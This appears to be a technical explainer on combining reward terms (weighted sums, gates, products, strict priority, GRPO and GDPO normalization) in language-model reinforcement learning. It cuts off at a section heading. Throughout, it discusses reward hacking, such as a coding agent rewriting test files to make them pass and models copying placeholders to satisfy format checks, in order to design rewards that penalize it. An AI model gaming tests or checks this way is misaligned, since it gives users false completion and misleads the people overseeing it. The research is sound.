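# Sums, gates, products and strict priority: how combined rewards rank user intent against task completion in language-model training

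## Reward terms, the rules for combining them, and a test of priority

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training that usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and imitate examples. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer makes the better answers more likely. The optimizer uses one number per answer, called the reward. But developers often want several things from an answer, such as correctness, a particular layout, limited length and respect for what the user asked. They score each of these separately, and each score is called a reward term. A rule then combines the terms into the single reward.

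The choice of rule matters most where the terms conflict. Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to make a broken program pass its tests without changing the test files. The task term scores whether the agent completed the task, for example by checking that the tests pass. The intent term scores whether the agent kept to what the user asked for and allowed. The outcome is intent-only if the agent leaves the test files alone but cannot repair the program, and task-only if it rewrites the tests until they pass. The combining rule determines which outcome earns more reward.

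### How training uses a reward

In each training step, the current model, called the policy, samples several responses to each prompt in a batch. A rollout is one sampled response, or one full run of an agent with all its actions. Scoring code gives every rollout a reward, and the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward rollouts less likely. The next step samples from the adjusted model.

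*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on its first widely known reasoning model, describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Over that run, an early version of the model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for school students, without first imitating worked solutions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers the method of choice for developing reasoning in language models.

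DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and uses that prediction as the yardstick for each response. GRPO drops the second network. Its yardstick is the other rollouts for the same prompt, so that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response's value in training depends entirely on how it compares with its peers. The formula for the advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces a rollout, is:

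A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is the reward of rollout i. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the rollout up and a negative one pushes it down.

If four rollouts for one mathematics problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 because only the first is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The population standard deviation gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, but the convention does not change which rollouts training favors.

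Two properties of the formula matter for combined rewards. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For this reason, the French company Mistral discarded such groups when training its first reasoning models (*Magistral*, 2025). The formula also removes differences of scale, so rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is harmless with one reward term, but with several it can cancel the weights a developer has set. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows this for groups that contain only two levels of reward.

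### Where reward terms come from

The reward terms that take the least computation come from short programs. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) scores answers to one set of factual questions by exact match with a stored answer, and scores mathematics with software that recognizes equivalent expressions. Other programs check only layout. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded its model for placing its reasoning between designated tags. Developers often combine many small checks like these. For grade-school mathematics, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 points for the right answer, 0.5 each for complete tags, the presence of a number and the expected structure, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block.

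The usual check for code is a set of unit tests, which run the submitted code on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Mistral ran each solution against 20 randomly chosen tests, allowed four seconds per test, and rewarded correctness only if the solution passed all of them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead rewarded correctness in proportion to the share of tests passed.

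Many responses can't be scored by matching a known answer or running a test. One option is a reward model, a network that learns to predict human or machine judgments and then scores new responses. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, each with a preferred response, and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It did not use such models for reasoning tasks because it had found that long training encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

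The other option is a model judge, an existing language model that receives the request, the response and a list of criteria, or rubric. For medical questions, Plesner and colleagues have the judge mark each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). Each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the positive weights. A response scores 1 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight. A single reward term may thus already be a weighted sum of judgments.

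### Format, constraints and intent

These sources differ in how much of the user's wishes they can capture. A format check covers the structure of a response. A constraint check covers requirements that the user stated, such as a minimum length, a keyword or a formal tone. A program can check length and keywords, but tone needs a judge. A judge of intent assesses whether the response does what the user wanted from the request as a whole, within the limits the user set.

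Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, show how a response can pass a format check without giving the user what they asked for. A user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and writes the pattern as "<<title>>". A program that looks for paired brackets accepts the literal text "<<title>>", even though it gives the user no title. Guo and colleagues added a judge that identifies the purpose of the instruction and decides whether the response fulfills it. A response earned 1 if it passed the programs, the stylistic criteria and this judge, and 0 otherwise. On a separate set of instructions designed to elicit such shortcuts, adding the judge cut the rate of exploitation from 14.53% to 7.60%.

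Agents raise harder cases because they act as well as write. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge that gives two scores to agents that operate websites. The outcome score records, as yes or no, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score, between 0 and 1, rates how well the agent carried out each part of the task, ignoring obstacles outside its control. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no credentials gets full process credit and fails on outcome. This is close to an intent-only outcome. An agent that buys the product and adds a warranty nobody requested also fails on outcome, even though it completed the purchase.

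The outcome score combines intent and completion in one verdict, and the process score mixes intent with competence, so neither measures intent alone. The judge also has to decide which instructions were firm. Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who wants a restaurant table will usually accept a different booking site from the one they named, unless they say otherwise. A plain constraint check would count the switch as a violation.

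Much of the research on combining rewards uses format or length as the second term because these are easy to score. Such a term can show how a combining rule behaves under training, but it is a narrow proxy for intent, since a response can score high on it without giving the user what they wanted.

### The combining rules

Let I be the intent score and T the task score, each between 0 and 1. A combining rule is a function that takes the two scores and returns one reward, R.

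**Weighted sum.** The rule multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

R = w_I × I + w_T × T

DeepSeek added its accuracy and format terms with equal weight. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent, combines a judge's rubric score and a rule-based correctness check with weights of nine to one. Under a sum, a high score on one term can compensate for a low score on the other, and the weights determine by how much.

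**Gate.** A gate pays one term only if another passes a check. Liu and colleagues write it with a threshold t: the dependent term keeps its value if the controlling term is at least t, and becomes zero otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a general form, R_goal + g(R_goal) × R_aux, in which the goal always pays and the auxiliary term pays only when the function g opens the gate. With intent as the goal, and scores of only 0 or 1, this becomes I + I × T. Halving it, so that the maximum is 1, gives:

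R = I(1 + T)/2

A rollout that follows the user's instructions but fails at the task still receives a partial reward of 0.5, called the base credit. Li, Woo and colleagues use a more general version in which a parameter λ sets the base credit. With intent as the controlling term, the reward is I(1 + λT)/(1 + λ), so the base credit is 1/(1 + λ), which equals 0.5 when λ is 1. Mistral's format gate gave 0.1 for correct formatting and a further 0.9 for a correct answer, which corresponds to a λ of 9.

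**Product.** The rule multiplies the terms:

R = I × T

When two terms are multiplied, a zero on either gives zero overall. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe multiplication as a continuous extension of gating, in which the gain from improving one term is proportional to the other. When both scores can only be 0 or 1, the product is the same as a gate without base credit and as the logical "and" that Guo and colleagues used.

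**Strict priority**, also called lexicographic order after the way dictionaries sort words, compares outcomes without adding their scores together. Outcome A ranks above outcome B if A has the higher intent score, or if their intent scores are equal and A has the higher task score. No gain on the task can make up for any loss on intent. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the idea for whole policies. The rule keeps the policies that achieve the best expected score on the first objective, or come within a set tolerance of it, and chooses among them by the second objective. *SPA* (2025) applies the same order to language models, for example with harmlessness first and helpfulness second. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a related scheme that ranks responses by how many hard rules they satisfy and breaks ties with graded principles.

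### Four outcomes and the test

With scores of 0 or 1 there are four possible outcomes, and each rule assigns them rewards as follows.

| Rule | Both terms met | Intent only | Task only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum, I + T | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, 2I + T | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Product, I × T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent gate with base credit, I(1 + T)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Task gate with base credit, T(1 + I)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
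| Strict priority for intent | first | second | third | fourth |

Every rule gives its highest reward when both terms are met, so the test of priority is in the two middle columns, where only one term is met. **Intent outranks the task in a reward only if the intent-only outcome earns more than the task-only outcome.** In the coding example, the agent that left the tests alone and failed must earn more than the agent that rewrote them.

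The weighted sum with double weight on intent, the intent gate and strict priority all pass. The equal sum fails because the two outcomes tie at 1. The task gate, which is the intent gate with the roles reversed, fails because it gives the higher reward to the agent that rewrote the tests.

The product also fails the test, although it can look like the strictest of the formulas. It gives zero reward to a completed task that went against the user's instructions, so completing the task can't compensate for violating them. But it also gives zero to the honest failure, so it doesn't rank user intent above task completion.

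The rules that pass still differ in the last two columns. Strict priority and the 2-to-1 sum rank a task-only outcome above one that meets neither term. The intent gate scores both zero, so an agent that has broken the user's instructions gains nothing by finishing the task.

Published rewards that combine correctness and format can give opposite results on the priority test. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.1 for a correct answer in the right format, 1.0 for a correct answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for neither, so correctness outranks format. Mistral's gate gives 1.0, 0, 0.1 and 0 for the same four cases before its separate adjustments for length and language, so format outranks correctness. Mistral had a practical reason for this, since its software needed the format to find the answer.

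When a reward has a designated main term, that term usually measures task success, so putting user intent first reverses the usual order. *CONCUR* (2026), which trains one model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, makes success on each task the main term. Li, Woo and colleagues gate brevity on correctness, and Liu and colleagues gate length in the same way.

Rewards with many small terms also need the test, because those terms can add up. For programming problems, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* lists 1.0 point for passing all tests, 1.0 for avoiding trivial solutions, 0.5 for tags, 0.5 for code that parses and 0.1 for visible reasoning. A program that fails its tests but meets all the other checks would score 2.1, more than the 1.5 for a program that passes its tests and otherwise earns only the 0.5 for parsing.

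### From rewards to advantages, and from binary to graded scores

The advantage formula determines how strongly each reward encourages or discourages a rollout. In a group with exactly one rollout of each kind, the 2-to-1 sum gives advantages of 1.16 for both terms met, 0.39 for intent only, −0.39 for task only and −1.16 for neither. Training therefore makes the honest failure somewhat more likely and the rewritten tests somewhat less likely. The intent gate separates these two outcomes more widely, with advantages of 1.31, 0.26, −0.78 and −0.78. Under the equal sum, both middle outcomes earn the mean reward, so their advantage is zero. The product gives 1.5 to the full success and −0.5 to each of the others, so training discourages the honest failure exactly as much as the rewritten tests.

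Strict priority ranks outcomes but doesn't give the numerical rewards that the formula needs. A developer who uses it with GRPO has to convert the ranks into rewards, and any conversion also sets how far apart those rewards are. Choosing 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives the same rewards as the 2-to-1 sum. With binary scores, the two rules then rank single outcomes the same way, though they can rank policies differently when the policies' outcomes are probabilistic.

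They also disagree when scores are graded. Suppose one rollout keeps fully to the user's intent but fails at the task (I = 1, T = 0), and another finishes the task but partly departs from the instructions (I = 0.6, T = 1). The 2-to-1 sum gives the first 2 and the second 2.2, so it ranks the second higher. Raising the weight on intent to 3 reverses the order, at 3 against 2.8, but a rollout with a milder departure (I = 0.7, T = 1) then scores 3.1 and again ranks above the first. With any fixed weights, completing the task outweighs a small enough loss of intent.

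The smooth gate, I(1 + T)/2, has the same weakness, giving 0.5 to the first rollout and 0.6 to the second. The product gives 0 and 0.6. Strict priority still prefers the first rollout. So does a gate with a hard threshold, which always gives I but adds T only when I reaches 1, so the first rollout gets 1 and the second gets 0.6. However, the hard gate's result depends on whether the judge scored a response at 1 or slightly below.

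## The case for a weighted sum

The usual way to combine reward terms is to add them. Many later recipes started from the equal-weight sum in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). A year later, Liu and colleagues described the general practice as adding up all the terms and running GRPO on the total. Sums are common partly because they take one line of code, but they also have properties that gates, products and strict orderings lack.

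### What a sum offers a designer

Under a sum, the model can learn from one term while it fails on another. Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at a hard bug. None of them repairs the program, but two leave the test files alone as the user asked. An equal sum gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87, and training makes the agent more likely to leave the tests alone. A product gives all four attempts a reward of zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group.

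The model would also learn from these four attempts under the intent gate, because the gate gives base credit. It would learn nothing if all four attempts broke an instruction, which is sensible if the agent rewrote the tests. But if one attempt repaired the program correctly and only ignored a request about naming variables, training with the gate would waste a repair that a sum would still reinforce.

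*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyzes this property in a training method that has no answer key and rewards agreement with the group's majority answer. When every response gives the same answer, the model learns nothing from the answer term, but adding a small second term lets it learn from the group again. The second term is capped so that it can't reverse the order of two responses with different answer rewards. When all the answers match, however, the term's coefficient roughly cancels in the advantage formula, so a term meant to be minor acts at full strength.

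A sum also rewards partial progress at a constant rate. Raising the task score by 0.1 adds 0.1 × w_T to the reward whatever the intent score is, whereas in a product the increase depends on the intent score. This suits reward terms with many levels, such as the one Liu and colleagues use for calls to external software tools. They compare the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with the correct ones, and scale the result from −3 to 3. If the correct call has two parameters and the model gets one value wrong, it has three of the four possible matches and scores 1.5. A strict pass-or-fail check would give it the same score as no call at all.

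Third, a weighted sum lets a designer accept a small loss on one term for a worthwhile gain on another. DeepSeek did this when its model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. It added a language term, equal to the share of words in the target language, directly to the reward. In the company's own tests, the term slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. Strict priority would have either limited the language term to breaking ties in task performance or let a single foreign word outweigh a correct answer.

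Finally, the weights make the designer's preference explicit, so others can inspect it. With weights of 2 on intent and 1 on the task, the designer is willing to give up at most 0.5 points of intent for one point of task completion. The same exchange rate applies to whole policies, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Suppose one policy follows the user's instructions in 95% of runs and completes 60% of tasks, while another follows them in 85% and completes 75%. The 2-to-1 sum gives them average rewards of 2.50 and 2.45, so it favors the first policy. An equally weighted sum gives 1.55 and 1.60, so it favors the second. The average of a product can't be calculated from these rates alone, because it also depends on how often both successes occur in the same run. A designer can give intent more priority by raising its weight, and if the scores have only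 a few levels, a large enough gap between the weights can make the sum imitate strict priority.

### A four-part reward for arithmetic

A recipe from June 2026 shows how such preferences look in practice. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, trained two small models on grade-school word problems. Their main subject is how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) should count in the update, but every method they compare uses the same reward, which adds four terms:

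- Correctness is worth 4.0 for the exact answer, 1.5 for an answer within 10% of it, 0 for other wrong answers, and −0.5 if the response contains no readable answer.
- Format is worth up to 1.5 for a complete set of tags around the reasoning and the solution. Partial sets earn less, and a duplicated tag costs 0.5.
- A further 1.0 is available for opening and closing the solution tag, or 0.3 for opening it only.
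- Visible calculation steps earn up to 1.0, which requires more than four steps.

The maximum is 7.5. The following table compares four responses.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Solution tag | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, full layout | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Within 10%, full layout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Correct, no tags or marked steps | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
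| Wrong, full layout | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

A correct answer with no formatting earns 4.1, and a wrong answer in perfect format earns 3.5. Correctness therefore counts for more than formatting, as Chawla and colleagues intended when they made it the dominant term. If we treat formatting as a narrow stand-in for the user's instructions, a response that only completes the task earns more than one that only follows the user's intent.

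However, the margin is only 0.6, and partial credit can outweigh it. An answer that is wrong by 8% but neatly laid out earns 5.0, which is 0.9 more than the bare correct answer. That may be reasonable for teaching a model to show its work, but not for a payroll calculation. Anyone can find the problem by adding up the numbers and fix it by changing one of them. Removing the 1.5 for near misses would lower the neat wrong answer to 3.5. A designer who wanted layout to come first could double the three layout terms, which would give the wrong answer in perfect format 7.0 and the bare correct one 4.2.

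The training record suggests that the layout terms supplied much of the learning signal. In the run that used the paper's own method on the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the average reward rose from 3.77 at step 30 to 7.21 at step 180, while accuracy on test problems rose from 64.8% to 68.6%. An accuracy gain of about four percentage points adds less than 0.2 to the average reward, so most of the increase probably came from tags and visible steps. However, each reward average covers only a few problems, and the accuracy gain is within the margin of error.

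### Why summing first loses information

A weighted sum has a technical weakness in GRPO, which computes advantages from the total reward. Adding the terms discards information about which of them produced the total, and dividing by the standard deviation then removes some of the differences between totals. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) as a fix.

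They illustrate the problem with the smallest possible case, two rollouts per prompt that can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean rises to 1, but the standard deviation doubles to 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Training therefore reinforces a rollout that meets both requirements no more strongly than one that meets a single requirement.

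GDPO keeps the sum but moves it to a later point in the calculation:

1. For each reward term separately, subtract the group's mean for that term and divide by the group's standard deviation for that term. Each rollout now has one advantage per term.
2. Multiply each of these advantages by the weight of its term and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of the results over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation.

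The last step keeps the advantages from growing as a designer adds more terms. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge. The step rescales all prompts together, so it doesn't merge cases that the first two steps separated.

In the two-rollout example, a rollout that earns both rewards when the other earns neither now gets an advantage of 0.71 from each term, or 1.41 in total. The table shows both rollouts' advantages in each case, with equal weights and before the final rescaling.

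| First rollout earns | Second rollout earns | Sum, then normalize | Normalize, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One reward | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Nothing | Both rewards | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One reward | Both rewards | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| The same as the second | The same as the first | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Normalizing each reward separately thus yields three sizes of advantage where GRPO yields two. As the number of rollouts or reward terms increases, the number of cases it can distinguish grows faster than GRPO's. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves this loss of distinctions under summing more generally. When the rewards are summed first, a rollout's own scores affect its advantage only through their weighted total, so different trade-offs with the same total get the same advantage. Normalizing first generally keeps them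 distinct.

Separate normalization also addresses a problem of scale. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, used the first two steps, with equal weights, some months earlier. They proved that if the terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first term has almost no influence.

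In a translation experiment, they trained a version of Meta's Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training on the raw sum of the two rewards raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. When they normalized each reward separately, accuracy was 0.66 and readability 0.69. In comparisons with the original model's translations, a model judge preferred these translations 68.8% of the time and those from the raw sum 35.6% of the time.

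This repair changes what the weights mean. In a plain sum, a weight sets how much each point of score counts, whereas in GDPO it sets how much each standard deviation within the group counts. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the spread of its term on that prompt. The designer no longer has to worry about terms having different ranges, such as −3 to 3 and 0 to 1, but how much a point of intent counts relative to a point of task completion now varies from prompt to prompt.

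### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses an external function and fills in its parameters. The rewards were the graded correctness term, from −3 to 3, and a format term that was 1 if all required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, on 4,000 examples for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. They ran each method five times and averaged the scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard tool-calling benchmark.

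| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO on the sum | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO on the sum | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO improved the smaller model's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over GRPO and its format by 4.3. The larger model gained 1.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. The benchmark results are averages with no measure of spread, so the smallest of these differences may be noise. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from reinforcement learning on the sum, and GDPO added a modest amount.

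The third row shows the results of a simpler repair, which is to omit the division by the standard deviation that makes totals of 1 and 2 look alike. This works in the two-rollout case, where the advantages become ±0.5 and ±1. But in training, the smaller model never learned the format, although its accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but the difference in scale may also have contributed. In groups where rollouts differ only in format, rewards differ by 1, while a difference in correctness can be as large as 6. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both kinds of group the same strength, and without it the format groups have little effect on the update.

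GDPO's advantage was larger on competition mathematics, where Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 29.8% of AIME problems before this training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. The share of responses over that limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO and to 10.8% with GRPO.

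Olaleye and colleagues got less consistent results when they compared the methods on a different tool-calling setup, also with Qwen2.5 1.5B. With two reward terms, GDPO and GRPO had similar held-out accuracy, at 0.474 and 0.479. With three, GDPO scored higher, at 0.446 against 0.397, though the GRPO runs varied widely. With four, GDPO earned more reward in training, but the two methods scored about the same on held-out problems, with 0.517 and 0.515 in two GDPO runs and 0.521 and 0.517 in two GRPO runs.

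Part of the explanation may be that GDPO had less to correct. In this setup accuracy and format both ranged from 0 to 1, and the other terms were zero unless accuracy was above zero, so the terms mostly rose and fell together. In groups of four rollouts, any nonzero standard deviation of a yes-or-no term is either 0.50 or 0.58, so dividing by it changes little. GDPO should matter more when the terms differ in scale or the groups are larger, both of which are common in practice.

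Dividing by the standard deviation can also do harm. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with an extra reward for their predictions. When every rollout in a group had failed the task, the division magnified small differences in that extra reward, and training collapsed. Omitting the division did work in this case, and the agents reached 51.6%, about the same as the 52.6% they reached with no prediction reward. GDPO-style normalization, with a cap on the extra term, also prevented the collapse, but the agents scored only 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluations, below comparable baselines. The division that let Qwen2.5 learn its format also amplifies differences that don't matter, and GDPO applies it to every term.

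Others have adopted the method despite these mixed results. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train an agent that searches for information, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) builds on it with weights that adapt as the model masters individual terms.

### Separate terms without a ranking

GDPO preserves more of the differences between terms, but it doesn't rank them. Suppose the first of two rollouts follows the user's instructions but fails at the task, while the second completes the task by breaking those instructions. The advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 on the intent term, and −0.71 and 0.71 on the task term. With equal weights they cancel, so both rollouts get zero, as they would under GRPO.

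More rollouts don't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would separate a group of three rollouts in which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights it does not, because the advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so the sums are again zero.

GDPO breaks the tie when one success is rarer in the group than the other, and it favors the rarer one. Suppose that of four rollouts, two follow the instructions but fail the task, one completes the task but violates the instructions, and one does neither. GRPO on an equal sum gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives each intent-only rollout 0.37 and the task-only rollout 0.63. If two rollouts had been task-only and one intent-only, the figures would be reversed. With the same equal weights, GDPO can therefore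 rank the rewritten tests above the honest failure on one prompt and below it on another.

Doubling the weight on intent makes the first of these groups favor the user's instructions, with 1.23 for the intent-only rollouts and −0.23 for the task-only one. The designer still has to choose the weights that produce this ranking. Liu and colleagues recognize this and discuss priorities separately from normalization. They found that weights alone did not reliably produce the intended priority when one term was much easier than the other, and recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one.

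## The case for gates and products

In a weighted sum, a high enough score for task completion can offset any failure to follow the user's intent, and a higher weight on intent only raises the score required. The argument for gates and products is that some failures should not be offset, however well the agent completes the task. A user who tells a coding agent to leave the test files alone hasn't agreed to let it change them in return for a passing build, and a reward that allows this trade trains the agent to make it.

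With a gate or product, a high score on one term can't make up for failure on another, because the failure cancels the credit. Which term ranks first depends on the direction of the gate. The same multiplication can withhold task credit from a rollout that broke the user's instructions, or withhold credit for good conduct from a rollout that failed at the task. Published rewards include examples of both.

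### Task credit behind an intent check

In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues give a response credit for passing scripted checks and meeting stylistic criteria only if IntentCheck, a judge of intent, also accepts it.

The earlier request for a blog post title in double angle brackets shows how this changes training. Suppose the model samples five responses, the number Guo and colleagues used. Two copy the placeholder text, one gives a real title in brackets, and two give a real title without brackets.

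| Response | Reward, scripts only | Advantage | Reward with IntentCheck | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied placeholder (two rollouts) | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Real title in brackets | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.79 |
| Real title, no brackets (two rollouts) | 0 | −1.10 | 0 | −0.45 |

With scripts alone, training reinforces the empty placeholder and the real title equally and discourages the two usable titles. With IntentCheck, only the complete success has a positive advantage. However, IntentCheck scores a good title without brackets no higher than a copied placeholder, so, like any product, it fails the priority test.

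Guo and colleagues measured gaming by writing trap instructions, which they call trip wires, and searching the responses for four shortcuts: copied placeholders, list entries with no content, repetition that satisfies a count (such as "p p p"), and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions whose responses contain at least one of these shortcuts. The researchers kept the trip wires out of the reward because a model trained against a measure can learn to get around it.

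When Guo and colleagues trained with scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.74%, far above the 14.53% at which the fall to 7.60% reported earlier began. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a common precaution against reward hacking, didn't keep the rate low. The measure covers only the shortcuts its designers thought to look for.

A standard benchmark, IFEval, would not have revealed the problem. It tests whether a model obeys constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. A version trained without IntentCheck gamed the trap instructions heavily but scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than the 87.43% scored by the best complete version, which had 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved under the veto, from a starting score of 79.48%, and its average on 12 tests of general ability stayed at 75.3%.

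An all-or-nothing reward needs prompts that the model sometimes gets right. Guo and colleagues generated theirs by adding constraints to ordinary instructions and having a model attempt each new version eight times. They kept an instruction if between one and four of the eight attempts passed, and otherwise revised it. After five rounds they had 7,324 suitable instructions and discarded 10,772 that no attempt had satisfied, some of which contained contradictory demands. Without this filter, the IFEval score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 83.73% to 79.11%, while its general ability barely changed.

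They also varied the size of the judge, which scored both the stylistic criteria and the intent. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model reached 83.73% on IFEval and kept its general ability, at 67.18% against 66.95% before training. With a judge of its own size, it reached 81.89%, but general ability fell to 64.70%. The small judge prevented the known shortcuts nearly as well, which suggests that a copied placeholder is easy to spot and that a weak judge harms training in other ways. Replacing the judge's checklist of specific questions with one general question lowered IFEval to 79.48% and general ability to 64.03%.

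### A veto that leaves partial credit

A gate can protect an instruction without treating every incomplete response as worthless. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, wanted a model that reasons and answers in Cantonese when the prompt calls for it. Cantonese has few written resources, and the Qwen3 models they started from often reasoned in standard written Chinese instead. Their reward is:

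R = m × g × (0.5 × r_task + 0.5 × r_aux)

The task term r_task scores correctness. The auxiliary term r_aux averages three scores, one each for visible reasoning steps, response length and reasoning length. The format gate g is 1 if the output opens with exactly one non-empty reasoning block, and 0 otherwise. It is also 0 if the block contains only filler such as "none" or "no reasoning", because an earlier version of the smaller model had left the block empty in 64.5% of its outputs.

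The multiplier m covers language and script. For a Cantonese prompt, m is 1 for a response in Cantonese, 0.55 for text that a classifier labels neutral, 0.10 for standard written Chinese, and 0 for text mainly in the Latin alphabet. A second factor lowers m if the response contains many simplified characters, since Hong Kong uses traditional ones.

Cheng and colleagues decided against simply adding a language score because, as a fourth auxiliary term, it would make up only one eighth of the reward, while half depends on a correct answer. The model could then switch language whenever that helped it find the answer. The table shows the calculation for responses in traditional characters that earn full marks on the other auxiliary terms.

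| Response to a Cantonese prompt | Language added | Language multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Cantonese | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, in standard written Chinese | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Correct, in English | 0.88 | 0 |
| Wrong, in Cantonese | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we treat language as a narrow stand-in for intent, adding the language term to the reward ranks the task first, while multiplying by it ranks the instruction first. The multiplied version passes the priority test because the auxiliary term acts as base credit for a wrong answer in the right language. The veto isn't absolute, since a correct answer classified as neutral gets 0.55, slightly more than the wrong answer in Cantonese.

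After reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64.17 to 73.16 on a multiple-choice test of Cantonese and general knowledge. An earlier checkpoint that did not reason consistently in Cantonese had scored 74.36. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.18 to 62.80 but stayed 6.71 points below that of its own earlier checkpoint. During its training, the language multiplier came close to 1 on every kind of task except programming, where it leveled off at 0.76. Cheng and colleagues trained each size once, so these results show that training under a language veto can work, but not how much the multiplication contributed.

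The first phase of training, which used arithmetic problems, half of them in Cantonese and a quarter in standard written Chinese, also had a side effect. Afterward, when prompts explicitly asked for written Chinese, 87.1% of the larger model's mathematics responses were still in Cantonese. The reward had penalized Cantonese when written Chinese was requested, as well as the reverse, but the model had learned a general habit of using Cantonese instead of following the requested language. Even with a veto on reward, a model may learn something simpler than the instruction the veto is meant to enforce.

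### Graded products and safe completions
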